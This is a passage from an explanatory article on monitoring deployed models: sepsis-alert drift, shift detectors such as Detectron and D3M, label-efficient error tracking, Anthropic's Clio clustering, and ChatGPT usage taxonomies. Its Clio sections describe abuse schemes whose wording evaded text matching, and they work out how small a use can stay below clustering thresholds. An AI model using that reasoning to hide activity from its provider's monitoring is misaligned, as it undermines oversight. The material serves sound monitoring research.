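Wong and colleagues then counted the alerts at 24 hospitals. The share of patients who triggered an alert each day rose from 9% three weeks before the first local case to 21% three weeks after it. The number of patients fell by 35%, partly because hospitals cancelled planned surgery, but the number of alerts rose by 43%.

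The missing patients explain only part of the rise. Even if none of them would have triggered an alert, the share would have reached only 14% (953 alerts among 6,634 patients). The patients who came instead may have been sicker, making many of the extra alerts correct, or the model may have flagged COVID-19 as sepsis. Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so the claim that the alerts were false rests on the hospital's own judgement.

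The model also performed poorly before the pandemic. DHInsights' *Predictive models need monitoring to avoid dataset shifts* reports that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases among Michigan patients from 2018 and 2019. A monitor designed to detect only deterioration would have treated that miss rate as normal.

Counting alerts each day would have been enough to detect the rise. In a hospital with 1,000 patients, a 9% rate means 90 alerts a day, and chance alone would rarely push the number above about 110. Two weeks after the first case, the average rate across the 24 hospitals was 15%, which would mean 150 alerts a day in a hospital of that size.

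*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) later simulated a more general monitor on the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. The monitored model predicted whether a patient would die within two weeks. The monitor ran a maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) test on the model's outputs, using a 14-day moving window. It found no shift for the pandemic as a whole but did find shifts in April 2020, during the first wave.

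Other results from Toronto show why a detected shift still needs investigating. One hospital changed the number of times it ran two blood tests, and the monitor detected both changes. For patients with respiratory disease, the model's AUROC (here, the chance that it ranks a patient who will die above one who will survive) fell by 0.12. Two other hospitals upgraded a different blood test, and the monitor found no shift. Subasri and colleagues could measure the fall in AUROC only because they already had records of who had died.

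### Two hospitals with identical records

A monitor that uses only a model's inputs cannot prove harm, however well designed it is. In a hypothetical example, hospitals A and B each have 10,000 patients, and the two sets of records match exactly, down to every temperature and blood test. The same model runs at both hospitals and raises alerts for matching sets of 1,000 patients. Of the patients with alerts, 400 have sepsis at A but only 50 do at B, where a new virus causes most of the fevers. Each hospital also has 100 sepsis patients without an alert.

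The model is wrong about 700 patients at A (7%) and 1,050 at B (10.5%). If the agreed limit is 8%, only B should get an alarm. But the monitor receives the same data from both hospitals, so it has the same chance of raising an alarm at each:

*P*(alarm at B) = *P*(alarm at A)

If the designers limit false alarms at A to 5%, the monitor will detect the harm at B only 5% of the time, however many records it reads.

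*Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* gives the example of a model trained on COVID-19 patients before vaccination, which would dangerously overestimate the risk of death once most people were vaccinated. If the records don't include vaccination, a vaccinated patient and an unvaccinated one can look the same to the model and face very different risks.

An operator can work without new answers by assuming that the right answer for a given record has not changed. The change is then a covariate shift, and the old error rates still apply within each group of patients. Suppose the model is wrong about 2% of patients without a fever and 10% of those with one. If the share with a fever rises from 20% to 50%, the overall error rate will rise from 3.6% to 6%, and the hospital can calculate this without any new diagnoses.

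However, Finlayson and colleagues say this assumption failed at Michigan because a fever no longer indicated what it had before. Podkopaev and Ramdas doubt that the assumption often holds in medicine. An epidemic changes how common a disease is, and mutations and partly effective vaccines change its symptoms.

### Training models to disagree

*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) introduces Detectron, a method that relies on the covariate-shift assumption. Detectron tests whether the training data determine what the model should predict for the new patients. If several models fit the training data equally well but disagree about the new patients, the training data provide little reason to trust any of them on those patients.

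The operator trains new classifiers of the same type as the original. Each gets a reward of 1 for every old case it classifies correctly and a smaller reward, λ, for every new case on which it contradicts the original model:

λ = 1 / (number of new cases + 1)

With ten new cases, λ is 1/11. Disagreeing with the original model on all ten therefore adds 10/11 to a classifier's reward, less than it gets for classifying one old case correctly, so training doesn't favor giving up accuracy on old patients. The method trains up to five classifiers in sequence, each to disagree with the original on the new cases where all the earlier ones still agreed with it.

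The operator repeats the procedure 100 times on old patients whom the original model never trained on. The test raises an alarm if the classifiers dispute more of the new cases than they did in 95 of those 100 rounds. Another version measures the spread of the classifiers' probabilities instead of counting disputes, and it usually detects more.

The table compares this version with black-box shift detection, which runs ordinary tests on the model's outputs. Both methods had a 5% false-alarm rate, and the new cases came from different hospitals than the training data did.

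| | 10 new cases | 20 new cases | 50 new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart-disease records, Detectron | 45% | 88% | 100% |
| Heart-disease records, black-box detection | 13% | 22% | 46% |
| Cancer tissue slides, Detectron | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Cancer tissue slides, black-box detection | 16% | 38% | 87% |

These results are impressive for so few patients. But every shift in Ginsberg and colleagues' main tests reduced the model's accuracy, so the tests don't show whether Detectron would also flag harmless shifts. Detectron also wouldn't help at hospital B, because the feverish patients there look just like earlier ones and the classifiers would all make the same wrong predictions about them.

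*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) tested a harmless change. Its method, D3M, gives the model a final layer that can produce many plausible versions of each prediction. It raises an alarm when the version that disagrees most with the model's usual answer does so unusually often. Unlike Detectron, D3M doesn't need the training data after release, so a hospital can run it without keeping old patients' records on the monitoring system.

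One model was trained on hospital records from before 2018 to predict death within 14 days. Its performance hardly changed over the following years, and D3M raised few alarms. Another model was trained only on patients aged 18 to 52. Its performance fell when older patients were added, and D3M detected the change.

D3M's results varied widely on small samples. With 50 heart-disease patients, it detected the shift 69% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points between runs. Nguyen and colleagues' comparison with Detectron also gives D3M an advantage, because D3M had a 10% false-alarm rate, while the Detectron figures match those that Ginsberg and colleagues reported at a 5% rate.

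### Tracking the error rate

An operator who can get labels doesn't have to assume that the right answers stay the same. Podkopaev and Ramdas test directly whether the error rate has risen by more than a tolerance, ε. The alarm rule is

*L*ₜ > *U*₀ + ε

where *U*₀ is an upper confidence limit on the error rate before release, and *L*ₜ is a lower limit on the average error rate since release. *L*ₜ comes from a confidence sequence, so the operator can check it after every label. If each limit has a 2.5% chance of being wrong, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%.

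This makes the rule cautious. In one simulation, Podkopaev and Ramdas had 1,000 labelled cases from before release, which put *U*₀ about 2.5 points above the measured error rate. They tolerated a further 5 points, so the alarm could sound only once *L*ₜ was about 7.5 points above the measured rate.

They also tried the rule on handwritten digits, with a tolerance of 10 points. They blurred some digits, drew zigzags over others and shifted others sideways or up and down. Only the shifts consistently triggered the alarm, although to a person they look like the mildest of these changes. A monitor that ranked the changes by how odd the images looked would have put them in the wrong order.

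The rule averages over the whole period since release, so it is slow to detect a change that comes late. Suppose a model has an error rate of 10% for its first 1,000 patients and 25% afterwards, and the limit is 15%. The average will not pass 15% until after another 500 patients, even if every label is available immediately. The change-point methods described earlier reduce this delay.

### A few human labels and many machine-made ones

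Labelling every case is expensive, so Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, let another model label most of them. At each step, people label a few cases and a judge model labels those and many more. The estimated error rate for the step is

*R*ₜ = *H* + η(*M*_all − *M*_few)

*H* is the error rate on the few cases according to people, *M*_few is the error rate on the same cases according to the judge, and *M*_all is the judge's estimate of the error rate on the larger set that people did not label. The weight η controls how much the judge's estimates count.

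Suppose people find errors in 18% of the cases they label, while the judge finds errors in 10% of those cases and in 12% of the larger set. With η = 1, the estimate is 18% + 12% − 10% = 20%. The judge is too lenient, but it is lenient on both sets, so the effect cancels out on average. The labeled cases happened to be slightly easier than the larger set, and the difference between the judge's two figures corrects for that.

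A bad judge therefore makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it. The best weight is

η = Cov(*h*, *m*) / ((1 + *n*/*N*) Var(*m*))

where *h* and *m* are the human and machine verdicts on a case, *n* is the number of cases people label and *N* the number only the judge labels. If the verdicts are unrelated, η is 0 and the judge has no influence. With one human label for every 15 machine labels and a correlation of 0.8 between the verdicts, the variance falls to 40% of its value with human labels alone.

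The alarm rule has the same form as before:

average of *R*₁, …, *R*ₜ − *w*ₜ > *R*₀ + *w*₀ + ε

*R*₀ is the estimate from before release, and *w*ₜ and *w*₀ are safety margins for sampling error. *R*ₜ can fall below 0 or rise above 1, and this wider range increases the margin *w*ₜ, which offsets part of the judge's benefit.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a small language model, Qwen2-VL-2B, which answered questions from medical exams and other standard tests. Each step had one case with a true label and 15 without. From step 200 they added questions that a larger model had got wrong. The average error rate passed the limit at step 280. The method raised the alarm at about step 500, while using true labels alone raised it at about step 530, so the method shortened the delay by about an eighth.

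The gain depended on the judge. When the weight η was adjusted as the data came in, the alarm came on average at step 450 with GPT-4.1, the earliest of the judges, and at step 509 with the weakest judge. When η was fixed at 1, the average for the weakest judge was step 528, barely earlier than with no judge.

Among runs without a harmful shift, the share that had raised a false alarm stayed below the 15% target at every step. The target applies to the whole run, so it is stricter than allowing a 15% chance of a false alarm at each check.

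In a separate test on images, the error rate passed the limit at step 600. The new method raised an alarm at about step 760, and a method that used only true labels raised one at about step 800. A method that used no new labels never raised one.

The false-alarm guarantee that Zhang and colleagues call "assumption-free" holds for any judge and any kind of shift, but it requires the labelled cases to be a random sample of current ones. Hospitals rarely have such a sample, because doctors test the patients they are worried about.

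### The case for making statistical monitoring standard

Only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the US regulator, the FDA, include a plan for monitoring after release, according to a review cited by Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*. They describe current monitoring as manual, sporadic and reactive, and warn that patients may already have suffered by the time doctors notice a decline in a tool's performance.

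They want every monitor to state its error rates and assumptions in advance, and to test for changed data separately from worse performance. If *M*₀ is the model's performance before release and *M*₁ its performance now, the performance test looks for evidence that

*M*₀ − *M*₁ > τ

where τ is the largest fall that would be clinically acceptable. A hospital can also set an absolute minimum for *M*₁, which would have been useful at Michigan, where the model had missed most sepsis cases from the start. Dolin and colleagues add that hospitals should search for the groups of patients most affected, because an average can hide them.

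Their scheme runs the performance test only after it detects a change in the data. This saves labels, but a hospital that tests only the inputs at the first stage will never run the performance test in a case like hospital B. Dolin and colleagues include a test for changes in the relationship between inputs and outcomes, but that test needs labels too.

Nurses found the problem at Michigan within weeks, and Finlayson and colleagues want hospitals to make such reports easy to file and to act on them. But nurses are much more likely to notice an alert that keeps going off than one that fails to go off for patients who later turn out to have sepsis, so the argument for routine measurement is stronger for the second kind of failure.

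Another option is to keep updating the model without diagnosing the shift. Subasri and colleagues found that retraining after detected shifts improved their model's performance during the pandemic. Dolin and colleagues object that a constantly changing model is hard to audit, and that without a separate test, updates may follow random noise and make the model worse.

### Labels that come late or that the alert has changed

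Even a hospital that measures performance has to wait for labels. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* describes a sepsis model for which 14.5% of alerts were right. To find out whether that share had halved, a hospital could check 200 alerts and raise an alarm if 20 or fewer were right. This test would give a false alarm about 4% of the time and catch the fall about 94% of the time. At 20 alerts a day, the test would take ten days plus the time to confirm the last diagnoses, so it would not be much faster than Michigan's nurses were.

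For a model that predicts death within two weeks, early labels are also misleading. The hospital learns of a death on the day it happens, but it can't record a patient as a survivor until the two weeks are over. A hospital that used each label as it arrived would overestimate the death rate. Subasri and colleagues conclude that waiting for performance to fall before updating a model is impractical, and that hospitals need monitors that work without labels.

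Dolin and colleagues suggest faster substitutes, such as laboratory results, billing codes or readmission within 30 days instead of 90. These can also drift. Finlayson and colleagues note that when hospitals received different payments for sepsis than for other causes of death, the number of recorded sepsis diagnoses rose measurably. A change in billing rules could therefore make a model appear to improve or deteriorate.

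A more awkward problem is that a useful alert changes the outcome. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* combined 18 studies of deaths and found that sepsis alerts were associated with a 19% lower risk of death. Wong and colleagues had written in 2021 that such systems had not been shown to improve outcomes reliably, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

Suppose a model flags 1,000 patients, 200 of whom would die if nobody saw the alerts. Staff respond, and deaths fall by 19% to 162. This lowers the share of flagged patients who die from 20% to 16.2%, which makes the model look less accurate even though its alerts are saving lives. If tired staff later start to ignore the alerts, deaths will return to 200 and the model's accuracy will seem to recover. A monitor that tracked only this share would therefore raise an alarm while the alerts were saving lives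 and stop once staff ignored them.

Alerts can also bias labels in the other direction. A doctor who sees one may order more tests and find sepsis that would otherwise have gone unrecorded, which makes the alert look more accurate than it is.

Dolin and colleagues do not include this problem in their list of open problems. A hospital can reduce it by running the model for a time without showing staff the alerts, as Finlayson and colleagues recommend before using a model in a new setting. But once doctors rely on an alert, hiding it may put patients at risk. The hospital could instead judge the model on something treatment can't alter, such as an infection already present in blood taken before the alert.

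### What carries over to chatbots

The argument about the two hospitals applies equally to chatbots, as in the earlier example of the regulator's warning about a hay-fever tablet.

Detectron is harder to transfer because it requires a model that chooses between fixed answers. Two language models can give a pupil different but equally good advice on revising for a history exam, so a difference between their replies proves little. The homework company could still use the method for a narrower decision, such as whether to answer a question or refer the user to a doctor.

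Prediction-powered monitoring needs only a score between 0 and 1, which a reviewer or judge model can give to free text. But Zhang and colleagues tested it on questions with known answers, so they avoided the difficulty of deciding what counts as an error. The company would do better to define a specific failure, such as recommending more than the maximum dose on the packet, than to ask reviewers whether a reply was good.

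Reviewers' mistakes limit what the company could detect. Suppose 0.1% of medical replies are dangerous, and reviewers catch all of those but wrongly mark 2% of the safe ones as dangerous. The measured rate will be about 2.1%. If the true rate doubles, the measured rate will rise only to about 2.2%, and the company would need roughly 130,000 human labels to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise at a 5% false-alarm rate. A judge model can reduce the number of labels needed, but it can't correct the reviewers' mistakes, because the method treats their verdicts as the truth.

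The choice of conversations matters as much as the number. If medical questions make up 1% of traffic, a random sample of 500 conversations will include about five medical ones. The company could sample only the conversations that a classifier flags as medical, but it would miss any dangerous reply in a conversation the classifier failed to flag.

A hospital usually finds out eventually whether a patient had sepsis, but the homework company never learns what dose a parent gave a child. The company can get labels only from reading conversations. A judge model can read most of them, but a person still has to read a random sample, including some of the most private ones.

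## Clio: finding unexpected uses by clustering conversations

The homework company can send medical conversations to a reviewer only because it knows that parents ask about medicines. An operator who doesn't know what people use a chatbot for must first find out, and a busy service receives far more conversations than its staff could read. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, built a tool called Clio to find these uses. Language models read the conversations, and Clio groups them by topic without a predefined list. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) explains how the tool works and reports what it found in a million conversations, excluding those of business customers.

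Clustering needs no reference distribution, so unlike a comparison with launch traffic, it can reveal a use that was there from the first day.

### From one conversation to a named cluster

Suppose the homework company runs Clio on 100,000 conversations. In one of them, a father types "my 6yr old has a temp of 39, how much calpol and can i give nurofen as well??" and then asks when to repeat the dose.

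A small, cheap model first records several attributes of the conversation, which Tamkin and colleagues call facets. Some are simple, such as the language or the number of turns. For the topic, the model answers a fixed question, "What is the user's overall request for the assistant?", in at most two sentences and without proper nouns. Here it might write that the user wants a safe dose of medicine for a feverish child, leaving out the brand names.

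Clio then turns this summary into an embedding of 768 numbers. Because it embeds the summary and not the original messages, it should place the father's question near other requests for doses, however people spelled them.

The next step is k-means clustering, for which the analyst chooses the number of clusters, *k*. The algorithm starts with *k* provisional centres and assigns each summary to the nearest one. It then moves each centre to the average of its summaries, reassigns the summaries, and repeats until little changes. This reduces

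*J* = the sum over all summaries of ‖*z* − *μ*‖²

where *z* is a summary's embedding and *μ* the centre of its cluster. Tamkin and colleagues found that conversations spread out continuously instead of falling into separate groups, so the borders between clusters are partly arbitrary.

A larger model names each cluster. It reads 50 summaries from inside the cluster and the 50 closest ones outside it, so that the name distinguishes the cluster from its neighbours. The father's cluster might be called "Calculate medicine doses for sick children".

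A thousand such names are too many to read in a list, so the model builds a hierarchy. It proposes broader categories for batches of about 40 neighbouring clusters, removes duplicates, assigns each cluster to the best category and renames the categories to fit the clusters they contain. It repeats this until the top level has a manageable number of categories. The father's cluster might sit under "Advise on family illness", which might sit under "Provide health advice".

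Analysts explore the clusters as a map or a tree, which they can colour by language, growth or a safety score. In ordinary research they see cluster names and counts but no messages. To protect privacy, Clio drops clusters with too few users or conversations.

The top level of Clio's hierarchy can hide specific uses. When Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on WildChat, a philosophical question and a request for help with training a language model both fell under "Explain concepts and solve problems across diverse fields". An analyst who read only that level would not learn that parents were asking about medicines.

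### What the accuracy test measured

To test the pipeline, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 chats on 20 known topics in 15 languages. Clio summarised and clustered the chats, then assigned each cluster to one of the 20 topics. It put 94% of the chats under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing, and its accuracy was above 92% in every language. On a second set of chats, about 18 harmful topics, its accuracy was 84%. Tamkin and colleagues attribute the drop partly to Claude's evasiveness about harmful topics and partly to overlap between topics.

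Staff also checked the steps separately on real conversations. They judged 96% of 200 summaries accurate, and found that about 3% of the conversations in a cluster didn't clearly belong there. The summaries failed mainly on long conversations about several topics, sometimes leaving out some of the requests. This matters because Clio puts each conversation in only one cluster, and about 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026). If a pupil gets help with fractions and then hands the tablet to a parent who asks about something else, the whole conversation may count as maths.

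Clio is cheap to run. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that it costs $48.81 per 100,000 conversations at 2024 prices, including $45 for the summaries. At that rate, a service could process a million conversations a day for about $490.

But the 94% figure is very weak evidence about whether Clio can find small new uses. The topics in the test averaged about 970 chats each, or 5% of the data, while a new use might account for one chat in 10,000. Clio also received the list of 20 topics before the final assignment. If it had put ten chats about insulin into a large cluster about healthy eating, all ten would have counted as correct as long as it assigned that cluster to the health topic.

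An operator could test this by planting 10, 30 or 100 invented chats on a new topic among 100,000 ordinary ones and checking how often a cluster name mentions the topic.

### The smallest use that can show up

K-means favours common uses, because a new centre reduces *J* more when it brings many summaries closer. If a cluster contains two groups of *a* and *b* summaries whose averages lie a distance *d* apart, splitting them reduces *J* by

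*ab* / (*a* + *b*) × *d*²

Suppose one cluster holds 990 questions about human biology and 10 about insulin doses, with *d* = 1. Splitting it would reduce *J* by 9.9. Another cluster holds 500 questions about adding fractions and 500 about dividing them, with *d* = 0.25. Splitting that one would reduce *J* by 15.6, so a spare centre would go to the fractions cluster and the insulin questions would stay hidden in the biology cluster. Splitting the biology cluster would reduce *J* more if at least 16 of its 1,000 questions were about insulin, or at least four if the insulin questions were twice as far from the rest.

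A distinctive use can therefore get its own cluster when it is quite small. As a rough guide, though, a use needs about as many conversations as an average cluster, and it must also pass the minimum size. With *n* conversations, *k* clusters and a minimum of *m* conversations per cluster,

smallest visible share ≈ the larger of 1/*k* and *m*/*n*

Say the homework assistant has two million conversations a month, and 200 of them (0.01%) are about insulin doses.

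| Conversations analysed | Clusters | Minimum size | Smallest visible share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 50 | 0.1% |
| 2,000,000 | 1,000 | 50 | 0.1% |
| 2,000,000 | 20,000 | 50 | 0.005% |
| 2,000,000 | 20,000 | 1,000 | 0.05% |

Only the third run is likely to show the insulin questions. Analysing twenty times as many conversations doesn't help unless the number of clusters rises too. The third run would cost about $980 and produce 20,000 cluster names. A hierarchy would help, but someone would still have to go through them.

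The minimum of 1,000 in the last row is plausible. The software developer Simon Willison reports that Anthropic aimed to have no cluster representing fewer than 1,000 users, and in 2026 Anthropic said it would raise its minimums substantially for future studies by outside researchers. Anthropic keeps *k* secret because abusers could use it to work out how much activity would escape notice. So outsiders can't calculate the smallest use that Clio would reveal.

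For safety investigations, Anthropic turns off the minimum cluster size, leaving only the limit set by *k*. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is still not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse.

Clio can also screen conversations before clustering them, which makes rare uses easier to see. If a model first picked out the 20,000 conversations about health, the 200 about insulin would make up 1% of the sample, and a few hundred clusters would probably be enough to separate them. This only works if somebody thinks to look at health conversations.

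### Abuse, launches and classifier errors

Tamkin and colleagues describe three ways in which Anthropic used Clio for safety. In the most convincing example, Clio found a large cluster of requests for search-engine keywords on the same topic from many accounts. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts were working together to produce spam and removed them. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), a summary for general readers, dates the discovery to late September of that year.

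Clio also found accounts that used the same elaborate prompt structure for sexually explicit role-play, and others that were reselling access to Claude. In several of these schemes, the wording varied enough to evade a search for matching text. An out-of-distribution score would probably also have missed the spam network, because a request for keywords is neither unfamiliar nor harmful on its own.

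These investigations give staff more access than research does. A few authorised people can trace a cluster to the accounts behind it and read conversations flagged as breaking the rules. Anthropic doesn't automatically ban anyone based on a cluster.

The second use is watching for problems around launches and major events. In October 2024 Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer. The company had tested the new ability but expected to have missed some risks, so it ran Clio on conversations in which Claude used a computer. Staff then refined the safeguards and acted against some accounts. In the months before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic also ran Clio on conversations about politics and voting. Most of the election-related activity it removed was ordinary campaigning, which its rules already banned.

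Tamkin and colleagues present both cases as monitoring for "unknown unknowns", but they don't name a harm from either that the testers hadn't foreseen. Screening may partly explain this, since Anthropic had already decided where to look.

The third use is finding errors in existing safety classifiers. A model rated 500,000 conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning they were, and the researchers compared each cluster's average rating with the share that Anthropic's classifiers had flagged. The two measures correlated fairly well, at 0.71. Where they differed, the classifiers had often flagged harmless conversations about CVs, network security and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. The classifiers had also missed many translations of sexually explicit text, and flagged only 31% of a cluster of "unconstrained" role-play on sensitive themes.

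For this comparison, Tamkin and colleagues treated the model's ratings as correct. On 200 conversations, those ratings had a rank correlation of 0.84 with human ratings, which is good but leaves room for error. If the model and the classifiers both miss the same kind of harm, the comparison will show no disagreement.

### Comparing clusters from two periods

Measuring a use's growth is a separate task from finding it. If an analyst clusters each month's conversations separately and matches the clusters by name or by the distance between their centres, a change in how conversations are grouped can look like a change in use. Suppose May's run produces "Calculate medicine doses for sick children" with 1,000 conversations, and June's produces "Treat fevers in children" with 600 and "Explain common painkillers" with 700. An analyst who matches the dose cluster to the fever cluster will conclude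 that the use fell by 40%. It may instead have grown by 30% and split across the two June clusters, or the painkiller cluster may include some chemistry homework.

Anthropic warns that two runs of Clio on the same data produce different clusters, so a difference in cluster size may reflect the models' randomness rather than a change in users' behaviour.

The company could instead pool the conversations from May and June, cluster them once, and count how many in each cluster come from each month. This approach suits a study by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, because the study's sample of Claude conversations spans the release of a new model.

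Pooling the two months solves the matching problem, but the company still has to test many clusters. With 1,000 clusters, a Bonferroni correction lowers the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.00005. If the May and June samples are the same size, a cluster of 100 conversations would need at least 70 from June to meet that threshold, so the use would have to more than double in a month. In a cluster of 1,000, a rise of about 30% would be enough. When July's conversations arrive, the company has to cluster all three months together, which changes the figures for May and June.

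A third option is to keep the cluster centres from May and assign every later conversation to the nearest one. The monthly shares are then comparable, but a new use has no centre of its own, so insulin questions would be grouped under biology every month.

The company could use fixed centres to follow known uses and a fresh clustering each month to look for new ones. Once it finds a new use, it can build a classifier for that use and run it on any older conversations it has kept. Anthropic likewise recommends using classifiers to measure how common something is, and clusters to understand what each category contains.

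Upgrading the models inside Clio can also change its results, because a new model may summarise the same conversation differently. Tamkin and colleagues planned to move Clio to the latest Claude models over time. After each upgrade, the company should process an old sample again with the new model before it compares months.

### Questions that produce misleading clusters

Clio is now called Anthropic Insights. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a trial in which three outside groups, from Stanford, Oxford and METR, designed their own studies with it. Each study covered about 250,000 conversations, and the researchers received clusters and counts but no messages.

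The trial showed that the results depend heavily on the question the model answers about each conversation. A badly worded question can put conversations in misleading categories, and these errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the originals. The groups therefore tested their questions on WildChat first. Some questions that worked there still produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic, because WildChat contains more casual and creative use.

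Questions that assume a problem are especially risky because the model may invent one. In Anthropic's hypothetical example, a researcher asks about each user's attitude to running, and the model infers that someone who wants book recommendations must prefer sitting still. If the homework company asked what danger each conversation posed to a child, the model would list one for every conversation, even harmless ones about fractions. Anthropic advises letting the model answer "nothing notable".

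Cluster names can also overstate harm, because the naming instructions slightly favour descriptions of harmful behaviour. This helps investigators avoid missing cases, but it makes the names a poor measure of how often harm occurs. The 2024 accuracy figures don't measure this bias, because they come from questions about a conversation's topic, not judgements about the model's behaviour.

### Clustering without choosing the number in advance

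K-means requires the number of clusters in advance, but an analyst looking for unknown uses can't know how many there are. Soroka, Chopra and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Evaluation of Multi-Turn Objective-Driven Interactions*, start with more clusters than they expect to need, then merge similar ones. A language model describes each cluster after reading ten summaries from inside it and ten from outside. The algorithm then takes the two clusters with the most similar descriptions and asks the model whether they belong together. If so, it merges them and writes a new description. It stops once the remaining clusters have failed to merge.

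Soroka and colleagues ran the method repeatedly on five sets of conversations and got very stable clusters on three. The other two, about programming and insurance, can sensibly be divided in more than one way. Insurance conversations, for example, can be grouped by task or by the kind of business insured. The method was more stable than having GPT-4.1 create labels as it read the conversations, which gave different results when their order changed.

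For the homework company, this would ease the trade-off in the table above. It could start with 20,000 clusters, so that the insulin questions might separate from the rest, and then merge the many near-identical clusters about fractions. But the starting number limits how many uses the method can find, and merging can't recover a use that k-means never separated. Soroka and colleagues tested the method on sets of at most about 1,000 conversations. Going from 20,000 clusters to 2,000 would take 18,000 successful merges. Each would require at least one decision by the model, and failed attempts would require more.

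Other clustering methods, such as HDBSCAN, don't need the number of clusters set in advance. HDBSCAN finds dense groups and can leave isolated points unassigned. Tamkin and colleagues tried it for building Clio's hierarchy but got better results with Claude.

### From clusters to new tests

Once a cluster about medicine doses appears, the company can check whether its safety assessment included anything similar and, if not, write test questions from the cluster's description. Anthropic has used clusters to create test material for another purpose, finding out which tasks a model prefers. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, covers the model's abilities and risks. According to the *Clio* entry in an online guide to that report, clusters of real usage informed 3,170 of the 3,600 tasks in the preference test.

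Test questions written this way cover the right topic, but a cluster's name doesn't show how people ask about it. A tester who sees only the name "Calculate medicine doses for sick children" won't know that parents leave out the child's weight or ask about two medicines at once.

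## ChatGPT in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan: fixed categories against open-ended discovery

A clustering tool like Clio produces new categories each time it runs, while OpenAI tracks ChatGPT use with a fixed set of categories. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, tried both approaches on the same 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Participants shared their complete ChatGPT histories for a fixed payment. A script on each person's device removed names and contact details before the upload.

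### Sorting conversations into a fixed list

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper with the same main title, introduced OpenAI's taxonomy. A language model reads a user's message and the ones before it, then chooses one of 24 labels, such as "translation", "computer programming" or "how-to advice". OpenAI has published the full prompt. For its monthly statistics, it combines the labels into seven broad groups. For example, "health, fitness, beauty or self-care" is part of "practical guidance".

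The prompt's labels describe the kind of help the user wants, so questions on one subject can fall under several labels. No label covers religion. In OpenAI's examples, a request to summarise the Book of Matthew goes under summaries, and a question about whether turkey bacon is halal under recipes.

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella gave the same definitions to GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. To limit the cost, they labelled each conversation once, from its first five exchanges, so they would miss any topic that came up later.

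### Discovering topics without a list

For the open-ended approach, the researchers turned the first ten exchanges of each conversation into an embedding and grouped each country's conversations into 500 small clusters. They merged the clusters with the most similar centres and used a tree diagram of the merges to decide where to stop. One language model named the resulting topics, another checked the names, and the researchers reviewed them. This gave 50 topics for India, 45 for Nigeria, 36 for Brazil and 53 for Pakistan, which cover 91% to 95% of each country's conversations.

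Merging the small clusters also creates broad categories. An average small cluster in India holds about 180 conversations, or 0.2% of the total, but an average final topic holds about 2%. A few hundred questions about children's medicine doses could form a small cluster and then be hidden when it is merged into "health and wellness".

### Checks against human labels

One of the researchers labelled 194 conversations by hand, about 50 per country, without seeing the model's answers. These labels were used to test two further classifiers, one for a conversation's purpose (work, coursework or personal) and one for the user's intent (asking, doing or expressing). Agreement between the hand labels and the classifiers, measured by Cohen's κ (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), was 0.82 for purpose and 0.55 for intent.

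The topic labels had weaker checks. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella compared the shares of the 24 categories with OpenAI's published figures, but matching totals can hide errors that cancel out. If a classifier labels 50 translation requests as editing and 50 editing requests as translation, both totals are still right.

Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a commentary on the OpenAI paper, reports that OpenAI tested its classifiers on 149 WildChat conversations, which the human labellers often disagreed about. WildChat also overstates programming by a factor of four to seven, according to an earlier draft of the four-country study, *How people use ChatGPT*.

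People can apply discovered topics about as consistently as any others. In *From Chat Logs to Collective Insights*, Zhang, Kim and Deng (2025) used language models to derive 28 topics and 455 subtopics from WildChat. On 100 conversations, agreement on topics was κ = 0.58 between two people and κ = 0.62 between people and the model. This shows that the model can apply the topics, but not that the list is complete.

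### What the broad groups contained

The table shows some of the largest topics that clustering found and, for each, the closest of OpenAI's 24 categories and the group in which OpenAI would publish it.

| Topic | Share of the country's conversations | Closest category | Published group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health and wellness, India | 8.0% | Health, fitness, beauty or self-care | Practical guidance |
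| Health and wellness, Brazil | 9.2% | Health, fitness, beauty or self-care | Practical guidance |
| Urdu–English translation, Pakistan | 7.2% | Translation | Writing |
| Self-reflection, Brazil | 5.5% | Relationships and personal reflection | Self-expression |
| Earning money online, Pakistan | 5.9% | None | Several |

Religious questions formed topics in Nigeria and Pakistan, and current affairs was Nigeria's second-largest topic, at 7.0%.

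Roy Chowdhury and Garimella conclude that the fixed taxonomy folds local uses into general categories. This is true of the seven published groups, but less so of the 24 categories underneath. Using those categories, they found that Brazil had the highest share of health questions and Pakistan the most translation. OpenAI could make such uses visible by publishing the finer categories. The religious questions and attempts to earn money online would still be hidden, because neither has a category in the existing list.

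The clusters also miss some uses. Religion is not among the topics for Brazil, yet one of the Brazilian conversations the researchers read was about a verse of scripture. Because they clustered each country separately, a use can be common enough to form a topic in one country but be scattered among other topics in another. To compare religious use across countries, they would have to define "religious questions" as a category and apply it to all four.

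### The rise in expressive conversations

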